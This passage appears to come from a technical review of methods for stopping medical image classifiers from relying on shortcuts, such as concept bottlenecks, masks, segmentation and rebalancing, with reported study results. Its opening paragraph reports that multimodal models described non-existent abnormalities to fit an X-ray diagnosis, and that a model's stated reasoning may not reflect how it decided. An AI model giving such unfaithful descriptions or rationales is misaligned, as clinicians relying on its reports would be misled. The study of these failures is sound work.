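Even when the image is present, a model may adjust its description to fit a diagnosis it has taken from elsewhere. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November with 40 real chest X-rays and 80 AI-generated photographs of patients. Half of the photographs showed a visible sign of the disease that the X-ray suggested, and the other half showed the same patients with something similar but unrelated, such as acne instead of chickenpox. GPT-6 Astra correctly described a port-wine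 stain, a harmless birthmark, when it received only the photograph, but described it as bruising when the photograph came with an X-ray that suggested an injury.

The table gives the share of the 40 unrelated photographs in which each model described a significant abnormality that was not there:

| Model | Photograph alone | Photograph with X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0% | 45.0% |
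| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% | 45.0% |

The increase for Gemini could be due to chance. The researchers chose the unrelated features to be misleading, an AI model scored the descriptions, and no clinicians took the test for comparison. With a matching X-ray, the models missed fewer of the real signs, but a description that changes with the X-ray is not an independent observation of the photograph.

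*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) cites earlier experiments with text-only models in which a model's written reasoning did not necessarily reflect how it reached its decision. The same caution applies to a rationale in expert terms. A model that reports the edge of a collapsed lung names a sign radiologists look for, but its answer may have come from the question or from a chest drain visible in the X-ray. A doctor can catch some errors by checking the statement against the X-ray, as the physicians did with GPT-4V, but this doesn't establish whether the model relied on the lung's edge. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, is built so that its diagnosis depends on the findings it lists.

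## Training models to decide through clinical concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* computes its diagnosis in two steps. One part of the model, *g*, turns the image *x* into scores for named clinical findings, called concepts. Another part, *f*, computes the diagnosis from those scores alone:

diagnosis = *f*(*g*(*x*))

Researchers hope this design will make models more robust, because a hospital's text marker is not on the list of concepts. Whether it does depends largely on how *g* computes its scores.

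### Grading knee arthritis through ten findings

Earlier programs had used the same two-step design, but ordinary neural networks became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested whether modern networks could decide through concepts without losing accuracy. Using 36,369 knee X-rays, they predicted the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the arthritis scale used in the knee pain study, with the two lowest grades merged. The concepts were ten findings scored by radiologists, such as joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification.

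The researchers trained the two parts in three ways. In the independent version, *f* learned from the radiologists' scores, while *g* learned separately to predict those scores from the images. In the sequential version, *g* learned first, and *f* then learned from its predictions. The joint version trained both parts together to minimize

loss = error in the grade + λ × total error in the concept scores

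A large λ keeps the scores close to the radiologists' own. As λ shrinks, the scores can drift toward whatever values help predict the grade, and at zero the model is an ordinary network.

The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 grades for the joint and sequential versions, 0.435 for the independent version and 0.441 for a standard network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task. On a second task, naming bird species, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9 percent of the time and the standard network 17.5 percent. The knee figures measure agreement with radiologists' recorded grades, not how the models compare with a radiologist reading the same X-rays.

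The design also lets a person correct the model. Suppose *f* adds 0.9 times the joint space narrowing score and 0.6 times the bone spur score. With scores of 2 and 1, the result is 2.4. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is an artifact can set its score to 0, and the result falls to 1.8. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing some of the model's wrong scores with the true ones, and report that this made the model substantially more accurate than a standard network.

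Knee grading is a favorable case, however, because radiologists assign the grade from these same findings, so correcting the findings supplies much of the answer. Many diagnoses depend on more than a short list of findings.

### What the structure guarantees

If two X-rays receive the same concept scores, a concept bottleneck model must give them the same diagnosis. A text marker can therefore change the diagnosis only by changing a score.

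But the structure doesn't control what *g* uses to compute each score. If most of the training X-rays with bone spurs came from one scanner, the detector could learn to recognize the scanner instead. Its output would still be labeled "bone spurs" and would still affect the grade. Checking the scores against radiologists' findings may not reveal this because, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, the images used for the check may contain the same misleading correlation. Correcting a score by hand doesn't reveal it either, because the correction tests only what *f* does with the score.

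Some evidence suggests that detectors behave this way. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency maps to examine concept detectors, and the maps indicated that a detector can be accurate without relying only on the features of its own concept. Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency maps can mislead, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from edited images would be.

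### How concept scores carry hidden information

A concept score can also contain more information than its name suggests, a problem researchers call *leakage*. Many concept bottleneck models pass on soft scores, such as probabilities, instead of a hard yes or no. Suppose a jointly trained model gives bone spurs a score of 0.70 in mild arthritis and 0.95 in severe arthritis. A reader would take both scores to mean that spurs are present, but *f* can use the difference to tell the two groups apart.

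*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

Here *y* is the diagnosis, *c* is the set of hard concepts and *ĉ* is the set of soft scores. *H* is the average remaining uncertainty, as in the formula for the penalty on ignoring an image. If half of the patients with spurs have severe arthritis, knowing only that a patient has spurs leaves an uncertainty of 0.69 about the diagnosis. In the example, the soft scores remove all of this uncertainty, so the leakage among these patients is 0.69.

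Leakage can occur even if the detectors are trained without the diagnosis. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that soft scores helped to predict the label when the concepts were irrelevant to it, and even when the concepts were random. Adding more random concepts increased the leakage. This happens because a soft score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no in the detector's feature space. One distance reveals little about the image, but many distances to different boundaries can nearly fix its position and so reveal much of what the features encode.

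*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test for leakage in a trained model. The test ranks the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the label, then adds them one at a time, starting with the least correlated. At each step, it compares how well the model's concept scores and the true values predict the label. If the scores predict it better, they must contain information that the true values don't.

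The clearest demonstration comes from *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), which used generated pictures of fictional robots whose type depended on their body parts by a known rule. One bottleneck model, using 12 concepts that CLIP, an image-and-text model, had labeled automatically, classified 71.9 percent of the robots correctly. When the researchers replaced its uncertain concept scores with the true values, accuracy fell to 53.6 percent.

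To find out why correct information had made the model worse, the researchers rounded the model's own scores to yes or no. This changed none of its answers about the concepts, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount, so the model had depended on the exact size of the scores. They observed the same drop on two real datasets. With accurately labeled concepts taken from the true rule, correction raised accuracy from 84.5 to 92.0 percent, compared with 88 percent for an ordinary network.

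### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should not try to eliminate leakage. A strict bottleneck can match an ordinary network only if the concepts are complete, meaning that they capture all the information in the image about the diagnosis. Real lists of findings are rarely complete. For example, the knee network explained more pain than the radiologists' grades did by using information outside such a list.

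Missing concepts can make a model less accurate. In one experiment with the robots, Skirzyński and colleagues used only the foot shapes that had appeared in training as concepts, although 40 percent of the test robots had other shapes. Even with every concept corrected, the model was right on 77 percent of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 92 percent of the rest. Three other designs, which pass on image information beyond the listed concepts, did not outperform the ordinary network either.

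Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing leakage but training the model to also predict well when a person has supplied all the concepts. The scores could then carry extra information without making corrections harmful. This may preserve accuracy, but it weakens the case for bottlenecks as a defense against shortcuts, because the extra information could come from the scanner as easily as from the tissue. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the concern about shortcuts legitimate but considers it a general problem of neural networks and does not try to resolve it.

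### Turning medical documents into concepts

Few image collections include expert scores for every finding. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, while seven used CheXpert and six used the knee X-rays. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced KnoBo, short for knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks, a method for building such models without expert scores.

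To choose the concepts, a program searched 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, for passages about each diagnosis. GPT-4 turned the passages into yes-or-no questions answerable from the image, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" The questions could not name the disease. The program then used each new question to search for more passages. From about 200 questions, the team kept the 150 that their detectors answered most accurately.

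To train the detectors for chest X-rays, a language model read 2,000 radiologists' reports for each question and judged whether each report implied a yes. The reports came from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection. The team then fitted a simple classifier to features *h*(*x*) from a frozen transformer:

probability of concept *c* = σ(*w*_c · *h*(*x*))

The skin photographs had no reports, so GPT-4V wrote descriptions of 56,590 of them instead.

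The diagnosis is a weighted sum of the 150 probabilities. Before training, a language model judged whether each concept should count for or against each diagnosis. Training then penalized weights that disagreed:

penalty = average of |tanh(*w*) − *s*|

Here *w* is a weight and *s* is its expected sign, +1 or −1. The function tanh maps the weight to a value between −1 and 1. If the expected sign is positive, a weight of 2 gives a penalty of 0.04 and a weight of −2 gives a penalty of 1.96. A model that counts lung opacity as evidence against pneumonia therefore incurs a large penalty, although this doesn't rule it out.

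KnoBo's detectors are fixed before it learns a diagnosis. If all the patients with one disease come from one hospital, the link between hospital and disease can affect the final weights but not the detectors.

### Reversing the confounder

Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on data resembling the training data (in-distribution) and on data where conditions had changed (out-of-distribution). They built ten tests, each with two diagnostic classes and one confounder. In the chest X-ray test with sex as the confounder, for example, all the training patients with fluid around the lung were of one sex and all those with collapsed lung tissue were of the other. The in-distribution images kept this arrangement and the out-of-distribution images reversed it, so a model that used only the patient's sex would score 100 percent on the first set and 0 percent on the second.

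On the five chest X-ray tests, a fine-tuned transformer averaged 96.7 percent in distribution and 17.0 percent out of distribution, compared with 89.7 and 58.8 percent for KnoBo. On the five skin tests, the transformer averaged 95.6 and 47.6 percent, and KnoBo 86.0 and 70.5 percent. (The last figure is the mean of only four tests. With the hospital test included, it would be 71.9.)

The averages hide large differences between confounders. The table also includes a transformer trained on the same concept labels as KnoBo's detectors, but without a bottleneck. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then out-of-distribution accuracy.

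| Images and confounder | Fine-tuned transformer | Concept-trained, no bottleneck | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, sex | 97.0 / 30.9 | 84.0 / 74.3 | 88.6 / 78.6 |
| X-ray, age | 97.4 / 3.2 | 79.8 / 53.8 | 88.8 / 38.8 |
| X-ray, position | 99.7 / 2.7 | 95.3 / 39.0 | 95.7 / 45.3 |
| X-ray, race | 89.4 / 48.2 | 80.4 / 76.4 | 84.0 / 79.0 |
| X-ray, NIH or CheXpert | 99.9 / 0.1 | 95.0 / 31.8 | 91.6 / 52.3 |
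| Skin, sex | 92.0 / 69.0 | 82.7 / 78.3 | 84.0 / 79.7 |
| Skin, age | 95.0 / 61.3 | 90.3 / 66.0 | 88.0 / 67.7 |
| Skin, body site | 94.8 / 38.3 | 84.3 / 50.2 | 80.7 / 58.8 |
| Skin, skin color | 96.9 / 59.2 | 87.3 / 73.1 | 89.2 / 75.8 |
| Skin, hospital | 99.2 / 10.0 | 99.6 / 27.9 | 88.2 / 77.5 |

The classes were balanced, so guessing would score 50 percent. KnoBo scored lower than that on X-rays when the link between the class and age or position was reversed, which means the confounder still influenced its answers.

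The two accuracies also show how large this influence was. Their difference is the average change in the chance of a given answer when the patient belongs to the other group but has the same diagnosis. Their sum minus 1 is the average change when the patient has the other diagnosis but belongs to the same group:

effect of the confounder = in − out

effect of the diagnosis = in + out − 1

On the age test, age group had an effect of 0.50 (0.888 − 0.388) on KnoBo's predictions and diagnosis had an effect of 0.28 (0.888 + 0.388 − 1), so age mattered almost twice as much as the disease. For the fine-tuned transformer, the effects were 0.94 for age group and 0.01 for diagnosis, so it had learned almost nothing about the disease. KnoBo did much better when sex was the confounder, with an effect of 0.10 for sex and 0.67 for diagnosis.

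Some of the age effect may arise simply because findings are easier to see in one age group than in the other. But KnoBo could also be using age itself, in two ways. Its final layer receives 150 soft probabilities, which together could carry a good deal of information about a patient's age. Some genuine findings, such as an enlarged heart, are also more common in older people, so a model can use them as signs of age even if it detects them correctly.

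### Where KnoBo's improvement came from

In these tests, the confounder predicted the training label perfectly, as it did in the COVID-19 collections. Nothing in the training images indicated that the disease was the better cue. Only information from outside could do so, and the reports supplied it. Yang and colleagues also tested several models that used this information in different ways:

| Model | X-rays, out of distribution | Skin, out of distribution |
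|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformer | 17.0% | 47.6% |
| Frozen transformer with a simple final layer | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| KnoBo's concepts plus a bypass for other image features | 30.6% | 52.0% |
| Bottleneck without trained concept detectors | 34.8% | 51.4% |
| Concept-trained transformer, no bottleneck | 55.1% | 59.1% |
| KnoBo | 58.8% | 70.5% |

The bottleneck alone helped little. The model in the fourth row predicts only from concepts, scoring each by how closely CLIP matches the image to the concept's wording. It did about as well as a frozen transformer with no concepts. The model in the third row has a bypass that lets other image features into the decision, and it was also no more robust than the frozen transformer.

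Training on concept labels made a much larger difference, even without a bottleneck. On X-rays, it accounted for 38 of the 42 points by which KnoBo outscored the fine-tuned transformer. KnoBo's lead over the concept-trained transformer was larger on skin images, mainly because of the hospital test, where KnoBo scored 77.5 percent and the transformer 27.9 percent. Excluding that test, KnoBo led by less than four points, about as much as on X-rays.

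The medical documents mattered less than the paper's title suggests. Yang and colleagues summarize each model with an overall score that combines the confounded tests with tests on ten ordinary datasets. When GPT-4 proposed the concepts without any documents, the score fell from 73.7 to 72.9 on X-rays and from 78.2 to 77.7 on skin images. Replacing the trained detectors with CLIP similarity lowered the score more, by 3.8 points on X-rays and 4.8 on skin images. Two medical students rated a sample of the X-ray concepts 3.70 out of 4 for relevance but only 2.77 for whether someone could verify them from the image.

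Removing the penalty on implausible weights lowered the overall score by 2.0 points on X-rays and 0.1 on skin images. Such a penalty is risky, though, because the expected sign can be wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this by forbidding a negative weight on a robot's knees when the true weight was negative. The detector recognized knees no better than chance, so ignoring them improved accuracy at first, and the constrained model would have looked better on an ordinary accuracy check. But correcting all the concepts then added only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model.

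KnoBo's robustness also came with a lower score on ordinary skin images. It averaged 78.1 percent across the five datasets, compared with 84.3 percent for the fine-tuned transformer. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to the automatically written descriptions, which were fewer and poorer than radiologists' reports. On ordinary X-rays, KnoBo scored higher than the fine-tuned transformer, 73.1 percent to 70.2 percent.

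None of these 20 datasets tested how a model performs at a new hospital. Ten had constructed confounding, and the other ten were split at random, so their test images resembled their training images. The researchers did not compare any of the models with clinicians.

### Removing and editing concepts

A named concept is easy to delete if an expert considers it a shortcut. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested whether deletion is enough to fix a model. One model used backgrounds such as beaches and forests to separate waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. When people deleted the background concepts, the model's accuracy on the hardest group of birds fell from 25.8 to 13.9 percent because it had little else to use. After ordinary retraining, it used new background concepts, such as water and bamboo.

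Their method, CBDebug, therefore changes the training data as well. It uses the deleted concept's own scores to estimate which images contain the shortcut, then gives more weight to images that lack the usual pairing of shortcut and diagnosis. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show a malignant lesion, half contain a ruler, and 40 percent show both. If rulers and malignancy were unrelated, only 25 percent would show both. A photograph of a malignant lesion therefore gets a weight of 25/40 = 0.63 if it contains a ruler and 25/10 = 2.5 if it doesn't. CBDebug also blends pictures of the unwanted concept into some of the low-weight images, so that the concept no longer predicts the label.

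On ISIC skin images with known shortcuts, where a language model chose the concepts to delete, the results were as follows:

| Treatment | AUC (± standard deviation over three runs) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.393 ± 0.037 |
| Deletion only | 0.417 ± 0.169 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 0.377 ± 0.059 |
| CBDebug | 0.580 ± 0.116 |

CBDebug clearly helped, but the final model was only slightly better than chance, and the result varied widely between runs. The study did not test other medical images or compare the model with dermatologists.

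In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) edited concept scores instead of deleting concepts. They used ovarian ultrasound scans from the Mayo Clinic and 34 concepts, such as solid components and fluid in the abdomen. When the model misclassified a scan, a program searched for the fewest concept scores it could change to correct the answer. They then added the changed scores to the training data and retrained the final layer.

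On 644 scans from a different group of patients, this raised accuracy from 74.0 to 75.3 percent, or about eight more scans classified correctly, while the AUC stayed at 0.839. An ordinary model without a bottleneck reached 73.0 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.840. On scans resembling the training data, the bottleneck model was less accurate than the ordinary one (85.0 versus 89.0 percent).

The researchers present these edits as a way to separate causal concepts from spurious ones, but the search alone cannot do this. It looks for values that produce the right diagnosis, whether or not they match the scan. A successful edit shows that the final layer relies on a score, but not that the score was wrong or that the concept is a shortcut. Clinical experts reviewed the edits, but the paper's results include no comparison between the model's accuracy and theirs.

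### Planted markers and real hospitals

Developers can also encourage a network to use concepts without forcing every decision through them. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) tried this for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. An early sign is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a retinal blood vessel.

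They made the training examples for this concept themselves. They cut microaneurysms out of annotated photographs and pasted them into pictures of healthy retinas. For comparison, they pasted in healthy patches of the same shape. A simple classifier then found the direction in the network's internal features that best separated the two groups. While the network learned to diagnose the disease, the researchers added the penalty

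penalty = 1 − cos(*h*, *ĥ*)

where *h* is the network's internal response to an image and *ĥ* is the part of that response that lies along the concept direction. The penalty is zero when the whole response lies along that direction and close to 1 when almost none of it does.

To test for shortcuts, the researchers added artificial markers that correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, then reversed the correlation in the test data. The penalty made the network substantially more robust, but only with settings from an earlier experiment on simple shapes. When the researchers instead chose the settings by measuring accuracy on data with the original correlation, robustness barely improved, because networks that used the markers scored higher on that data.

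Gains on real external data were much smaller. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50 percent, after training on one collection of retinal photographs:

| Model | Internal test | Average of five external datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.8% | 57.2% |
| With concept penalty | 94.7% | 58.3% |
| Concepts plus a bypass | 96.4% | 59.8% |
| Concepts plus a bypass, with concept penalty | 95.2% | 61.2% |

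The ordinary network lost almost 40 points on the external datasets, and the penalty recovered about one point. The improvement was statistically significant overall, but on most individual datasets it was smaller than the variation between training runs. The penalty may have helped less here than with the planted markers in part because shortcuts caused only some of the external drop. Cameras, patients and grading habits also differ between collections, and a penalty that favors microaneurysms cannot correct for all of those differences. The study did not compare its networks with eye doctors.

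The model with a bypass in the table did better than the ordinary network at new sites, although a model of the same kind was no more robust than a frozen transformer without concepts in Yang's constructed tests. Success against a reversed confounder therefore poorly predicts which design will do best at another hospital.

### When the concepts themselves change

A finding can look different at another laboratory and still mean the same thing. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained concept bottleneck models to recognize five types of white blood cell under the microscope and tested them on two outside collections. One concept was the color of the cell's interior, which was mostly blue in the training images but often pink in one outside collection, Raabin-WBC.

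They used two network designs, VGG16 and ResNet34. They also trained a version of each with extra labels indicating which concepts clinicians would favor.

| Model | Training collection | Scirep | Raabin-WBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 99.7% | 84.1% | 75.1% |
| VGG16 with clinical knowledge | 99.8% | 84.0% | 77.2% |
| ResNet34 | 99.8% | 80.3% | 37.4% |
| ResNet34 with clinical knowledge | 99.7% | 83.0% | 16.7% |

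The last model was less accurate than random guessing among the five types, which would be right 20 percent of the time. Clinical knowledge didn't reliably help on skin images either. On a second collection with more varied skin tones and rarer diseases, accuracy fell from 77.7 to 62.9 percent for the ordinary ResNet34 and from 77.4 to 62.3 percent for the version with clinical knowledge.

He and colleagues then used a few labeled images from the new collection to find concepts whose scores had become unstable. They set some of these scores to zero and doubled others, without retraining the model. With four images of each cell type, this raised the ordinary ResNet34's accuracy on Raabin-WBC from 37.4 to 55.0 percent, but raised the ordinary VGG16's by only one point. Retraining on the same number of images raised ResNet34's accuracy to 75.7 percent on Raabin-WBC but lowered it to 63.0 percent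 on the original collection.

These differences between laboratories and patients occur naturally, so the results are a better guide to clinical use than those from a test that reverses a confounder. But the study included no model without a bottleneck, so it does not show whether deciding through concepts helped or hurt. It also did not include human readers.

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, did include a model without a bottleneck, although their images were photographs of everyday objects and birds. They added noise, blur and other damage to the images. At the most severe level, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82 to 91 percent of the object photographs, depending on the model, and average accuracy fell from 70–75 percent to 27–35 percent. The underlying image features changed much less than the concept rankings.

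A simple classifier on those same features, with no concepts, was more accurate than all three bottleneck models on both clean and damaged images. Keeping only the concepts with the most stable scores and retraining the final layer on them improved accuracy on moderately damaged images by 0.7 to 1.3 points for the objects and 1.8 to 9.5 points for the birds. But choosing concepts for stability doesn't ensure that their scores reflect their medical meaning. In a hospital, the most stable score could belong to a concept that the detector identifies by which scanner took the image.

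## Training models to look in the right place, and other remedies

A concept bottleneck restricts which findings can affect the diagnosis, but each concept detector can still use any part of the image. Developers can instead train a network to rely on the region that an expert has outlined as diseased in each training image, called a mask, and to ignore the rest. They don't have to know in advance which shortcut the network would otherwise use, but someone has to draw the masks, and the method assumes that the shortcut lies outside them.

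### Penalizing sensitivity outside the mask

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, compared several ways of using masks on chest X-rays. One of them, GradMask, builds a saliency map into the training loss:

loss = error in the diagnosis + λ × ‖(1 − *m*) · ∂|*f*₁(*x*) − *f*₀(*x*)| / ∂*x*‖

Here *f*₁ and *f*₀ are the network's outputs for "disease" and "no disease", and *m* is 1 for pixels inside the mask and 0 for those outside it. The double bars combine the values for all pixels into one number. The penalty is zero if a slight change to any pixel outside the mask leaves the difference between the outputs unchanged.

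Another method, ActDiff, makes a copy of each image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. It penalizes the distance between the network's internal features for the original and the shuffled copy. The simplest method trains the network only on the shuffled copies.

The researchers built two confounded tasks. For the enlarged-heart task, they took 90 percent of the patients with the condition from one collection (PadChest or NIH) and 90 percent of the patients without it from the other. For the pneumonia task, they linked the disease to the projection in a similar way. They reversed both links in the test images. The table shows the test AUC and how much the saliency maps overlapped with the masks (the area they share divided by the total area they cover together).

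| Training method | Enlarged heart, AUC | Overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scrambled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

A rule based only on projection would have an AUC of about 0.10 on the reversed pneumonia test, so the ordinary network's 0.20 suggests that projection dominated its predictions. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, not far below the 0.76 that an ordinary network reached after training on data without the link between projection and pneumonia. But the saliency maps overlapped less with the radiologists' boxes with ActDiff than without it. Across all the X-ray training runs, better overlap was not associated with a better AUC, although it had been in a toy test with a planted square, where the cue had a definite location.

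The gains on the heart task were about as large as the variation between training runs. When there was no link to correct, the methods could do harm. ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for an enlarged heart and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. The researchers did not compare the networks with radiologists. They also chose each method's settings on images with the reversed link. Without such help, the concept penalty that Corbetta and colleagues tested had lost most of its benefit.

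Newer evidence also suggests that a well-placed saliency map is a poor indicator of whether a prediction is right. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH images and tested them on images from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each prediction, they divided the share of the saliency inside the chest region by the share of the image that the region covers. If the chest region covered half of the image and contained 80 percent of the saliency, the map would score 1.6.

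In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of the findings the DenseNet reported were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the most chest-centered maps lowered this to 50.3 percent, while keeping the half with the most confident scores lowered it to 42.1 percent. On NIH images, choosing findings by their maps was slightly worse than keeping them all. The region used to score the maps included the whole chest, so a map could score well while highlighting the wrong part of a lung. Radiologists took part only in marking findings, and 88.8 percent of their points fell on the finding, compared with at most 57.5 percent for the networks' maps.

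### Outlining the disease itself

Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) reached a more encouraging result in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*. They compared networks trained on ordinary yes-or-no labels with networks trained to draw a box around the disease or mark its exact pixels. They measured performance when the misleading cue no longer accompanies the disease, which they call robust AUC.

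| Training labels | Robust AUC for pneumothorax |
|---|---|
| Yes or no for the whole image | 0.46 |
| Box around the pneumothorax | 0.72 |
| Exact outline | 0.82 |

For melanoma, training on exact outlines gave 0.73, while training on yes-or-no labels did worse than chance. These figures compare training methods, so they don't establish clinician-level accuracy.

Outlines can help stop a network from using chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax. With a yes-or-no label, the whole X-ray of a treated patient counts as an example of pneumothorax, including the pixels that show the drain. With an outline, most of the drain's pixels count as "not pneumothorax" because they lie outside the trapped air. A network that marks the drain therefore makes an error in training, even if every patient with a pneumothorax has a drain. Saab and colleagues prove a version of this argument, assuming that the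 cue and the disease never overlap.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, location labels improved performance when a misleading link changed. Viviano and colleagues doubted that better-placed saliency caused the improvement, but Saab's comparison was not based on saliency placement. Differences in study design probably explain the rest of the disagreement.

Saab's cues were mostly objects confined to one part of the image, such as drains and ink marks. Viviano and colleagues used the hospital and the projection as cues, and a mask can't exclude these because they change the whole image, including the part inside the mask. Zech and colleagues had found that most small squares of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify its source.

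The labels also supplied different information. Saab's networks had to produce the outline themselves, so they received many examples of diseased and healthy tissue within the same image. Viviano's networks produced one score per image, and the mask only discouraged them from using certain pixels. For the enlarged heart, the mask was one circle that hid the edges of every X-ray, rather than an outline of the disease. Like gradient saliency maps, a penalty on gradients also registers only the effect of slight changes to the image.

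### Choosing how much to outline

An outline that is too tight can exclude evidence a doctor would use. To judge whether a heart is enlarged, for example, a radiologist compares its width with that of the chest. Parmar (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, found that networks trained to use only the abnormal region did no better on outside data than networks trained the ordinary way, and that parts of the background helped with the diagnosis. Wider outlines, drawn for each task to include everything relevant, significantly improved the same methods, but the methods still outperformed ordinary training only with more training data.

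Outlines also take a lot of work to draw. Saab and colleagues estimate that once a clinician has found the abnormality, a yes-or-no label takes one click, a box takes a few and an exact outline takes about 100. When they had few outlines, adding training methods that make better use of scarce labels raised robust AUC by five points.

Using the outline of the lungs takes less work, because a program can draw it. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to distinguish lung masks from a classifier's heat maps, then trained the classifier to produce heat maps that the second network classified as masks. The images came from a public COVID-19 database with masks that another network had drawn. They report more lung-centered maps and more stable predictions. But the training directly reduced something close to the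 amount of heat outside the lungs, so less heat there is weak evidence that the classifier relies less on shortcuts. A lung mask also doesn't exclude traces of the scanner that appear within the lungs.

### Mapping the tissue before diagnosing

Developers can also split the work between two networks, so that the diagnosis depends only on a map of the tissue. De Fauw and colleagues did this in 2018 with three-dimensional scans of the retina. One network labeled the tissues and signs of disease, such as fluid, throughout the scan. A second network received only this map and produced the diagnosis and a recommendation on how urgently the patient should see a specialist. The researchers found these recommendations about as accurate as those of eye specialists.

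The split also made it easier to change scanners. Scans from a new machine look different, but the map represents fluid the same way whichever machine produced the scan. De Fauw and colleagues therefore retrained only the mapping network on scans from the new machine and left the diagnostic network unchanged.

The diagnostic network receives no brightness values or sensor noise, so the scanner can affect its answer only through the map. This design resembles a concept bottleneck, except that the map also preserves the position, size and shape of each finding. As with a concept bottleneck, genuine findings can still reveal a patient's age. The networks that produce the maps can also take shortcuts, such as using measurement marks a clinician left on an image.

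*A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation* (Hooper, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests a simpler version that needs no second network. A network marks the pixels that show disease, and the program reports disease if the number of marked pixels exceeds a threshold. The tests covered pneumothorax in X-rays, melanoma in skin photographs and neck fractures in CT scans. With all the training data, mean AUC was higher than an ordinary classifier's by 2.6 percent for pneumothorax, 0.6 percent for melanoma and 6.1 percent for fractures. With a tenth of the data, the gains were 10.0, 6.9 and 2.8 percent. Robust AUC rose by up to 44.8 percent. The study did not compare the networks with doctors.

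Part of the reason is that pixel labels separate disease from background more sharply than image labels do. Let *D* measure how much the distribution of pixel values differs between two groups (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Hooper and colleagues prove that

*D*(healthy pixels, diseased pixels) ≥ (share of images with disease / share of pixels with disease) × *D*(pixels of healthy images, pixels of diseased images)

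If half the images show the disease but only 1 percent of pixels do, the difference between pixels is at least 50 times the difference between images. The advantage should therefore be largest for small abnormalities.

The simple rule generally did better than classifiers trained on the mapping network's internal features. It suits only diseases that occupy a definite part of the image and that a doctor can diagnose without the background. It does not suit estimating a child's bone age, for example, because there is no clear region to outline.

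*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier system that combined several of these steps. It located the lungs, searched them for pneumothorax, and was also trained to recognize chest tubes. The paper reports comparable performance on x-rays with and without tubes, and the system found cases of pneumothorax that had been missed. Saab and colleagues point out that such a pipeline needs many labels and must be redesigned for each disease.

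### Balancing the data and separating the features

If developers know the confounder, they may not need to know where a doctor looks. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, equalizing the two hospitals' pneumonia rates in the training data was enough for a network to do about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. The simplest way to create this balance is to repeat the training images that break the pattern.

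Müller and Berens tested this in February 2026 with patient sex as the confounder in detecting pleural effusion. In 95 percent of the training X-rays, the patient was either a man with effusion or a woman without it. Out of 1,000 images, 475 would show men with effusion, 475 women without it, 25 men without it, and 25 women with it. Using each of those last 50 images 19 times would make all four groups equally large.

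They compared rebalancing with methods that separate disease features from confounder features. The network produces two short lists of numbers, *z*₁ for predicting the disease and *z*₂ for predicting sex, and training minimizes

loss = error in both predictions + λ × dependence between *z*₁ and *z*₂

One measure of dependence is distance correlation, which is zero only if the two lists are statistically independent. Another is mutual information, which an additional network has to estimate. The adversarial method uses a single list and trains the network to make sex unpredictable from it.

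| Training method | AUC, sex unrelated to effusion | AUC, link reversed | Accuracy of reading sex from the disease features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

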